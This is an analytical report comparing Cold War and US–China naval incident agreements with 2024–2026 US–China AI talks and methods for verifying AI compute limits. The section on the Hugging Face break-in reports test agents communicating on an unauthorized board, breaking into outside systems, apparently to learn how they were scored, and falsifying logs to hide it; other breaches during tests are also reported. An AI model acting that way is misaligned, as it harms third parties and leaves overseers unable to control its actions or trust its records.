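### Compared with the 1972 agreement

| | US–Soviet agreement, 1972 | US–China talks, 1998 | Pacific code, 2014 | US–China rules, 2014–15 |
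|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Signed agreement to consult | Voluntary | Not binding |
| Coverage | Warships and military aircraft on and over the high seas | Discussion of both sides' sea and air forces | Naval ships and aircraft that meet unexpectedly | Naval ships and military aircraft |
| Conduct | Specific bans, such as on mock attacks | None | Safe distance, signals, no aiming of weapons | Much the same, with added rules for intercepts |
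| Complaints | Through naval attachés | Special meeting if both agree | No procedure | Annual assessment |
| Annual review | Between the two navies | Between the two defense ministries | None | At the meetings set up in 1998 |

The 1972 agreement and the 2014 code are most alike in their instructions to captains. The agreement committed ships to "remaining well clear to avoid risk of collision" (quoted in Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*), and the code contains much the same instruction.

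Legal force probably matters less than it seems. No court enforced the 1972 agreement, and the superpowers largely kept to the SALT II limits for years although they never ratified the treaty. A more serious difference is that the US–Soviet reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, whereas China suspended the maritime talks for more than a year over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

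### The dispute over economic zones

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state controls fishing and seabed resources in an exclusive economic zone that extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States holds that foreign militaries may sail, fly and gather intelligence there, as they may on the high seas. China's foreign ministry opposes any military activity in its zone without permission. General Fan Changlong, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, told the United States to stop its "close-in" surveillance.

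The United States has never ratified the convention, but it observes the customary law reflected in it, as stated in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014). The bilateral rules also cite the convention's requirement of due regard for other states' rights, but Washington and Beijing interpret that requirement differently. China wants American surveillance to end, whereas in 1972 both superpowers wanted to keep watching each other's fleets and needed only to agree on how to do it safely.

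China also collects intelligence in other countries' economic zones. Valencia, who is sympathetic to Chinese concerns, concedes that it spies on the United States and Japan this way, but argues that American operations are more intrusive because they include interfering with communications and provoking Chinese defenses to react. That may explain why Beijing feels threatened, but China's own conduct makes it harder to argue that the law requires permission.

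A commentary in China-US Focus asks whether the Chinese navy should keep a safe distance from a ship it believes is harming China. It also notes that American fighters intercepted Russian military planes 55 miles off Alaska in September 2014. The United States does intercept foreign aircraft near its own coast, but its complaint is about how closely and aggressively Chinese pilots fly.

### The Impeccable and the Decatur

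In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded USNS *Impeccable*, an unarmed American surveillance ship, about 75 miles south of Hainan. Their crews dropped wood in its path and tried to hook the sonar equipment it was towing. China said the ship had broken Chinese and international law by operating in its economic zone without permission. The Americans said the ship had a right to be there. The 1998 agreement contained no rule against any of this. The 2014 rules would have helped little, because only one of the five vessels belonged to the Chinese navy. The others were government patrol ships and fishing trawlers.

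On 30 September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of USS *Decatur*, an American destroyer passing near Gaven Reef in the South China Sea, and the *Decatur* had to turn to avoid a collision. China said the American ship had entered waters around its islands without permission and that the Chinese destroyer had warned it to leave. The United States said the *Decatur* was exercising freedom of navigation.

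Both ships were warships, so the code and the bilateral rules clearly applied, and gaps in coverage can't explain this case. In a 2015 article carried by MarineLink, the American defense scholar Michael O'Hanlon described the code as a way to avert accidents caused by "reckless or somewhat overly assertive navy captains". In 1972 the American and Soviet navies both worried about such captains. The Chinese destroyer, however, was enforcing its government's policy, even if its captain chose how close to go.

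Defense ministers from Asia and the Pacific also endorsed guidelines in 2018 that encourage military pilots to identify themselves and avoid provocative maneuvers, according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US defence chiefs agree to Asean rules on encounters between warplanes*.

### More than 180 intercepts

In October 2023 Ely Ratner, the Pentagon official responsible for Asia, said there had been more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft since the autumn of 2021, more than in the previous decade. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that the total was at least 300 when allied aircraft were included. *Department of Defense Releases Declassified Images, Videos of Coercive and Risky PLA* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023) describes 15 of the American cases, with photographs or video of each. In ten of these, a Chinese fighter came within 50 feet of the American aircraft.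 The closest approach, on 24 May 2022, was 15 feet to the side and 10 feet below. On 12 July 2023 a fighter released eight flares 900 feet from an American plane.

Ships had close encounters as well. On 3 June 2023 a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American one, according to *China’s air and maritime coercion*, a report by the Australian institute ASPI. Soon after the Pentagon published its pictures, a Chinese fighter intercepted an American B-52 bomber at night in poor visibility, according to Pacific Air Forces' *Unprofessional Intercept of US B-52 over South China Sea*.

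The Pentagon's videos are good evidence for the individual cases, but the total depends on which flights American officers classified as risky, and the Pentagon did not say how many intercepts were safe. China rejected the American account, and its foreign ministry said the danger came from American ships and aircraft travelling a long way to show their strength near China.

Ratner called the intercepts a "centralized and concerted campaign", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Lives Are at Risk’*. The Pentagon said China was trying to make the United States and other countries reduce or stop lawful operations near areas that it claims. A frightening pass can achieve this without a collision if the United States responds by flying less often or further away. A rule that made each encounter safe would remove that pressure. Soviet harassment at sea may have had a similar purpose, but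 the American navy could respond in kind.

The timing of the rise supports the Pentagon's explanation. The air annex had been in force for six years when the number of incidents jumped, so its wording and pilots' ignorance of the rules are unlikely causes. Chinese leaders still have reason to avoid a crash, which could kill their own pilots and start a crisis they can't control. Both governments therefore want to prevent deaths, but China has less interest in making American patrols easier.

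### Coast guards and militia

China often confronts foreign ships with non-naval vessels, such as coast guard cutters and the fishing boats of its maritime militia, whose crews the state organizes and can call on for this work. *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* notes that most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law enforcement ships and aircraft, while the code covers only naval ones. The ordinary collision regulations apply to all ships, but they did not stop the trawlers from blocking the *Impeccable*.

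In July 2014 the two governments promised to start including coast guard officials in the group working on the bilateral rules, but the rules they signed that November applied only to naval ships and military aircraft. Extending them to the coast guard should be possible, since its crews wear uniforms and follow government orders. Covering fishing boats would be harder, because Beijing can deny that it directed a particular crew.

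### Should there be a full treaty?

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, an American legal article written before the 2014 rules, gives six reasons not to copy the 1972 agreement:

1. The Chinese navy lacked the Soviet navy's global reach, and a treaty would raise its prestige and perhaps its budget.
2. Washington and Moscow both wanted free use of the seas, while Washington and Beijing interpret the law in opposite ways.
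3. A treaty between navies would not cover the civilian vessels that do most of the harassing.
4. A Cold War agreement would define China as an enemy.
5. China has a record of broken promises and intimidation towards its neighbours.
6. Existing collision rules are sufficient.

Valencia calls the argument about status "arrogant and short-sighted". The argument is also weaker now that the Chinese navy has more ships than any other. Prestige may even be useful, as it was with the Soviet admirals, although the Chinese navy's existing meetings have not given it enough influence to prevent suspensions.

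The fifth and sixth reasons are also weak. The United States signed the 1972 agreement with a government it expected to cheat, after collision rules had failed for years to keep the two fleets apart. China itself used to raise the fourth objection, but it accepted bilateral rules in 2014.

The legal disagreement and the civilian vessels are better grounds for doubt. Valencia suggests starting with voluntary guidelines on what militaries may do in each other's economic zones. This would address the cause of the encounters, but the United States would have to limit surveillance it considers lawful and necessary. American officials made the opposite choice in 1972, when they refused fixed distances. A treaty that did not limit surveillance would be easier for Washington to sign but would offer Beijing little that it wants.

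### The meetings of 2025 and 2026

The two militaries have again held regular talks under the 1998 agreement since 2024. In November 2025 they met in Hawaii, reviewed typical encounters at sea and in the air, and assessed how each side was applying the 2014 rules, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025). A working group met there again on 28 and 29 May 2026 to review the period since the November meeting.

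The 2026 annual session took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. Global Times reported that the two sides reviewed the year's encounters, discussed safety measures and agreed on topics for the 2027 working group. The Chinese navy described the exchanges as "candid, practical and constructive" in a statement carried by Arab News (2026). Its account of the session did not give the number of incidents or mention any new rule or change of practice.

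## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The United States and China have agreed to talk about artificial intelligence and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have set no limits on what either may build. Their AI agreements are even more limited than their rules for ships and aircraft. By late November 2026, these agreements consisted of a sentence about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a planned channel for warnings, and an unwritten understanding on military decisions.

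### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024–2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that their governments described the plan differently from the start. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced systems, while the Chinese statement listed AI as one of several subjects for cooperation, alongside others such as counter-narcotics.

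The first round of talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Americans outlined the gravest shared risks and the Chinese complained about export controls, the American rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chronology from Fudan University in Shanghai mentions only in-depth discussions of risks and governance. McGuire is describing his rivals, but Chinese leaders and companies have made the same complaint about chips in public. The planned second round did not go ahead after Donald Trump returned to the White House.

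In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each would presumably have kept people in charge of its nuclear weapons anyway, so the statement was shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues, who judge a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done.

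Interest in talks revived in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and let selected organizations use it to strengthen their systems. None of the organizations was Chinese, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May. Neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments, but said the dialogue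 was meant to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

### The two texts of September 2026

American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. Trump and Xi met on 24 September. The White House published its fact sheet late in the evening on 25 September, and China published its own list of results the next day.

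The table compares the American wording, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), with the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
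| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention |

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He uses it for AI in general, so the two texts probably describe the same channel. An official could still argue later that "SI incident" covers only accidents with the most advanced systems, much as Washington and Moscow argued over what counted as a "heavy" missile under SALT.

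### Shenzhen and the unwritten understanding

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

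Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In a speech at the summit, Trump said the technology needed watching, but he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He later told NBC that he and Xi both favored at least minimal safeguards. Asked what these would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

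It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials. The Korea Times had interpreted the September wording as referring to the leaders' own meeting. If that is right, the dialogue was their conversation in Shenzhen, and it had little substance, since it produced no published definition of an incident and no details of the channel. The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December.

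Bessent made the most substantial claim about Shenzhen the day after the meeting, when he told CNBC the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The US government broadcaster VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

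Bessent spoke first of "any" military decision, then of "major military actions", and then of launching a "major military operation". The last version would leave out a single drone strike, and perhaps a cyberattack. The word "involved" is also vague, because even an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

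McGuire predicted that nuclear weapons would be "a class of one", the only military field in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. The Shenzhen understanding doesn't yet prove him wrong, because nobody has published its terms, and under Bessent's narrowest description of it, each military could use AI for almost everything it does now.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The case for an incident channel rests mainly on what AI agents did in the summer of 2026. An agent is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

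METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). The test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. According to VOA, the agents also falsified logs to hide their actions.

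Other cases followed. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest breach happened in April, about three months before the disclosure. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into several US government sites, although the Associated Press said only that they had probed them.

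If AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure without orders, the intrusion would look much like a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that it wasn't one.

### What the channel leaves open

Neither September text defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that one likely trigger for using the channel would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate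 attacks that use AI. A government is unlikely to report an attack it ordered, so in practice the channel could cover only accidents and attacks by outsiders.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel. Triolo thinks it would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the government institutes that already study AI safety. Sisson wants anything involving nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly.

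The published texts do not require a reply or set a deadline for one. China has been free to decline calls on the defense telephone link, and messages on an AI channel with no rule about replies could also go unanswered.

Private firms run the most advanced American models, so Washington may not hear about an accident and be able to warn Beijing. Triolo says each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

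### If the victim had been Chinese

Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company like Hugging Face on the same dates. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press accounts give enough dates to work out what Washington could have said, and when.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Washington could have told Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked | Nothing, because OpenAI had not connected its agents to the attack |
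| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | Only that it would ask American companies to check |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them | The likely source, and that OpenAI was stopping it |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR published their findings | How many agents took part and what they seemed to want |

The earliest useful warning could have come a week after the attack ended, if OpenAI had told the government the same day. By then Beijing might have known about the intrusion for at least four days and traced it to American computers.

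According to EconoTimes, Bessent said either side should be able to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. In this case the victim knew first, so a channel limited to such warnings would have carried nothing from 16 to 20 July, when Beijing was deciding how to respond. The channel would have worked better if Beijing could ask whether an intrusion came from an American system and Washington had to check with its companies. The drawback is that asking reveals what Chinese defenders have detected.

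A message on 20 July would have needed to tell Beijing that the intruders were probably a company's test agents and that no official had ordered the attack. To be useful, it would also have needed to include the internet addresses the agents used, the accounts and passwords they had taken, any code they had left behind, and the name of an engineer the Chinese could call. It should have admitted what OpenAI didn't yet know, since the agents had falsified logs and a first account might be wrong.

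Beijing would have had reason to doubt the message, because a government that had ordered the attack would have sent the same one. Chinese engineers could have compared the addresses with their own records and watched whether the activity stopped when Washington said it would, much as Kosygin used his ships to check Johnson's denial in 1967. Fuller proof would have required handing over OpenAI's logs, which a rival might also use to learn how to break into other systems. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

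### What should the talks be for?

In *AI Dialogue with China*, published before the May summit, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, supports talks but opposes any binding terms. It cites the 1922 naval limits, which Japan abandoned after its partners had planned their fleets around them, and the Soviet breach of the biological weapons treaty. R Street expects an AI agreement to fare worse, because a research programme that broke it would look the same as one that complied. However, the United States probably gave up little by joining the biological weapons treaty, since Nixon had already renounced the American weapons. R Street also objects to Bessent's leading role because it thinks the Treasury should not set technical norms for AI safety.

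McGuire wants a dialogue confined to safety, combined with "maximum pressure" through tighter export controls. He estimates that China is eight months behind the United States and that stricter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. In his view, Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep its promises for fear of being caught. He rejects both helping China catch up and waiting for an AI version of the Cuban missile crisis.

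Cold War experience gives his plan mixed support. American missiles in Europe helped persuade Moscow to accept the INF Treaty, but Moscow agreed to freeze strategic weapons only when it had nearly caught up with the United States. A wider gap might lead Beijing to spend more on closing it.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want technical officials to meet regularly to compare how they test models and to reduce a few dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with biological or nuclear weapons, and failures that damage critical infrastructure. They think both the pressure and the bargaining are irrelevant, and neither side would make its own precautions conditional on the other's. The meetings would not cover export controls, Chinese access to American models, or China's preference for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

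This would be easy to start, and an exchange of testing methods could make both countries safer. But it asks each government to do only what it already thinks wise, so it can't help when a government would take a precaution only if its rival did too. In July the two writers also thought a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too ambitious for the next phase of talks. Two months later the governments promised a channel, though without the red lines.

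Beijing says it wants cooperation on safety and fewer restrictions on technology. In September Xi told Trump the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and work together to prevent misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. McGuire regards Chinese interest in safety talks as a way to get American technology, and Xi's remark about sharing strengths is consistent with that view. But China accepted the incident channel even though neither September text included any concessions to China on chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but three days later Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety.

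## How compliance with an AI agreement could be monitored

None of the published US–China texts on AI limits what either country may build, so neither government has yet had to prove compliance. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that in mid-November 2026 even the incident channel was not operating, and that senior officials mostly contacted each other directly. An agreement with limits would need a way to check compliance, and how well the checks worked would depend mainly on what the two sides chose to limit.

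### What a rival could observe

| Possible commitment | What the other side could observe | Nearest Cold War method | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on large data centers | Buildings, cooling equipment, power use | Satellite photographs of missile silos | Well for large sites, but a photograph doesn't show what the computers are doing |
| Limits on chip stocks | Factory output, sales records, serial numbers | Accounts of uranium and plutonium; monitors at missile factories | Fairly well for new chips, less well for the millions already sold |
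| A cap on the size of training runs | Little from outside; records and measurements on site | The 1974 limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests | A numerical cap works for both, but no distant sensor can measure a training run |
| Tests before a model's release | Whatever results the developer shares | Exchange of data from missile test flights | Partly, since a rival can't confirm the results without access to the model |
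| Limits on military use | Almost nothing | Radiation detectors that told one missile from another | Badly |
| A ban on some kinds of research | What researchers publish or tell others | Defectors and spies | It carries over, with the same long delays |

A training run is the long calculation in which a model learns from data, and engineers measure its size in arithmetic operations. The largest runs keep thousands of specialized chips busy for months. Most proposals therefore limit chips and operations as a stand-in for the danger a model poses. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025) would rather limit what a model can do, but concede that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

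Large data centers are the easiest to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But finding a site is not enough to verify compliance, because a data center, unlike a single-purpose missile silo, can be used to train a banned model one week and answer customers' questions the next.

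### Accounting for chips

The closest precedent for counting chips is the inspection of civilian nuclear industry by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Baker, in his 2023 study of nuclear verification, describes how it works:

1. Each country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has, and where.
2. Inspectors count and measure the material, then leave seals and cameras so that they don't have to recount everything on the next visit.
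3. The agency looks for undeclared sites, often with tips from national intelligence agencies, and asks to visit them.

A government can lie in its declaration, but a detailed lie is easier to disprove, because a visit to a single site may contradict it. The IAEA's early system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting the country, and governments then gave the agency more power to look beyond declared sites. Baker finds no known major failure by the strongest nuclear inspection systems. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because he also knows of only a few serious attempts to cheat them.

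Chips are harder to track than uranium in one way, because they give off no radiation, but very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record each new chip and follow it to the data center where it is installed. Taiwan would have to agree, as it has with nuclear inspections. It lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States, and it says it considers itself bound by the principles of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, although it is not a party to the treaty today.

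The chips already in use are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15 percent in specific buildings. Many of the remaining 4.5 million probably belong to smaller companies that investigators could identify with more work, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million would still be untraced. A government joining an agreement would have to accept that uncertainty at the start, although it would shrink as old chips wore out.

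Baker argues that counting chips would be no harder than the nuclear tasks governments have managed, provided that engineers develop affordable ways to check a chip without exposing its owner's secrets and governments set up a limited inspection system early. Governments could then expand that system quickly if they became more worried. Nuclear inspection grew this way, from research reactors to a country's whole nuclear industry, and from medium-range missiles to long-range ones. Baker roughly estimates that the inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones or less, but he adds that governments are less willing to pay for AI security than for nuclear security.

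### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, have written the most detailed draft of a US–China agreement. They believe that an AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction, so they want to stop anyone from building one, possibly for decades. Their draft would work as follows:

1. Within 120 days, each country finds every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It moves the chips to declared sites, or declares the sites where they already are.
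2. It gives a joint technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and updates it every 90 days.
3. It gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors must be able to reach every site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.
4. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Any factory they can't monitor stops making AI chips.
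5. Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission.
6. If inspectors can't establish what a group of chips is doing, its owner has to switch it off.

Much of the draft agreement's monitoring system comes from earlier treaties. START required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other where their weapons were, and the INF Treaty let inspectors live outside missile factories. The draft gives both Washington and Beijing a veto over the technical body's decisions, which avoids the dispute over the veto that divided the Americans and Soviets in 1946.

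The limits are far stricter than anything the two governments have discussed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3×10^24 operations to train, so the draft would ban training runs smaller than some that companies have already completed. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the draft with three other proposals that set an outright cap, and found caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to accept their terms. They suggest starting with information exchanges and adding the rest in stages. Inspectors could begin with clusters of more than 100,000 chips and move on to smaller ones as they became better at finding them. The 1963 test ban similarly left out the explosions that were hardest to detect.

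### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, identifies six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. If all six were fully developed, each could expose a violation that the others had missed.

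The power meters would be part of a procedure similar to a financial audit:

1. The operator of a data center declares which programs it ran, and keeps the code, the data and records of the intermediate results.
2. Meters show how hard the chips were working, and so roughly how many operations they carried out.
3. A separate computer, which both countries have checked and locked, runs parts of the declared work again to see whether it gets the same results.
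4. Inspectors add up the declared work and compare it with the total from the meters. A large gap means the chips did something the operator hasn't declared.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could be certain a chip was complying by switching it off, but that this would also stop useful and profitable work. The audit is worth the trouble because re-running samples would let the permitted work continue.

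A chip could also keep the record. It would start only with approved software, log what it ran, and sign the log with a code that nobody could forge without breaking into the hardware. Some AI chips already have simple versions of these features, which companies use to protect their customers' data. But those features protect a chip's owner from outsiders. Under a treaty, the owner might be the one with a reason to tamper with the log, so the hardware would need to be much more secure.

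| Method | How ready it is |
|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence work | In use |
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | In use at nuclear sites; would need adapting |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Registers of chips and factory tracking | Companies have many of the records, but no joint system exists |
| Meters, data taps and re-running of work | Needs research, building and testing |
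| Chips that report securely on their own work | Two to five years away for versions that could withstand a capable government |

The last estimate of how long the technical methods will take to develop dates from 2024. Scher and colleagues wrote more than a year later that they knew of no significant progress since, and still expected development to take two to five years. Until the methods are ready, they would station inspectors permanently at the data centers. Baker and colleagues also think a determined government could probably defeat the methods in their present state, so an agreement signed now would rely mostly on people.

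### Tests, military decisions and research

The United States and China already test some advanced models domestically. A US government center has carried out about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms and require safety assessments before a public launch, as a China technology analyst explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Neither country gives outside evaluators a legal right to stay in a laboratory while it develops a model.

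In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin doubt that either government knows enough about its own companies to inform the other. The American testing center has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British equivalent, and no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report dangerous capabilities. China has stronger legal powers but divides them among several agencies and has no central testing body.

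Even a well-funded center could only report its own results. Under START, the two sides exchanged data from missile test flights, and each could compare what it received with its own radar observations. A foreign government can't observe a test run on an AI company's computers. To confirm a result, it would have to run the same test on the same model and verify that the company later released that model.

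Military promises are even harder to check. Neither government has explained how it would monitor the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In the INF inspections, inspectors could tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use this example to show that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. They find no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. A drone also looks the same whether an officer or a program chose its target. Limits on computing power wouldn't help much either, because many narrow military systems need only a small model.

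Research leaves the least to observe. The draft agreement would ban work on better training methods and enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But the Soviet biological weapons programme also employed thousands of people, and it stayed hidden for years. Inspectors at data centers could help by checking that each approved training run used only permitted methods, but they would learn of a new method only when someone tried it on many chips.

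### How long a hidden cluster would need

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations, which is near the middle of the range of proposed caps, and one side has 10,000 undeclared chips. An H100 can carry out at most about 9.9×10^14 operations a second, and at 40 percent of that speed it delivers about 4×10^14. The forbidden run would then take

10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 4×10^14) = 2.5×10^7 seconds, or about 289 days.

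With 1,000 chips it would take ten times as long, almost eight years. These times depend on how efficiently the chips work. Scher and colleagues assume simpler arithmetic and less idle time. Under those assumptions, the larger cluster would finish in about 117 days.

Better algorithms shorten training further. According to a 2024 estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, the later a cheater began, the less time it would take to train a model with the ability that requires 10^26 operations today.

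| Start of the run | Operations needed | Time with 10,000 chips | Time with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| In one year | 3.3×10^25 | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| In two years | 1.1×10^25 | 32 days | 322 days |
| In three years | 3.7×10^24 | 11 days | 107 days |

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to locate large data centers within days or weeks. Inspectors could then get inside quickly if the agreement gave them the right powers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can go to a suspect site within 12 hours of giving notice, and Wasil and colleagues point out that the country can't refuse. At today's efficiency, inspectors looking for the cluster of 10,000 would have months to spare. In two years they would have about a month, and in three they might arrive after the run had finished. A register updated every 90 days would also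 be too slow by then, even for chips at declared sites.

The eight-year run makes the smaller cluster look safer than it is. If algorithms kept improving, a run that began two years from now would finish less than three years from today. That is still a long time to search, but Scher and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone could find a site with only 1,000 chips.

Lowering the cap makes the search much harder. A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in three days, and a cluster of 100 would reach it in 289. Reaching a cap of 10^27 in 289 days would take 100,000 chips, and a site of that size is very hard to hide. The higher cap is therefore easier to verify, but it allows far more capable models. A cap on operations also doesn't cover the abilities a company gets by letting a finished model spend longer on each answer.

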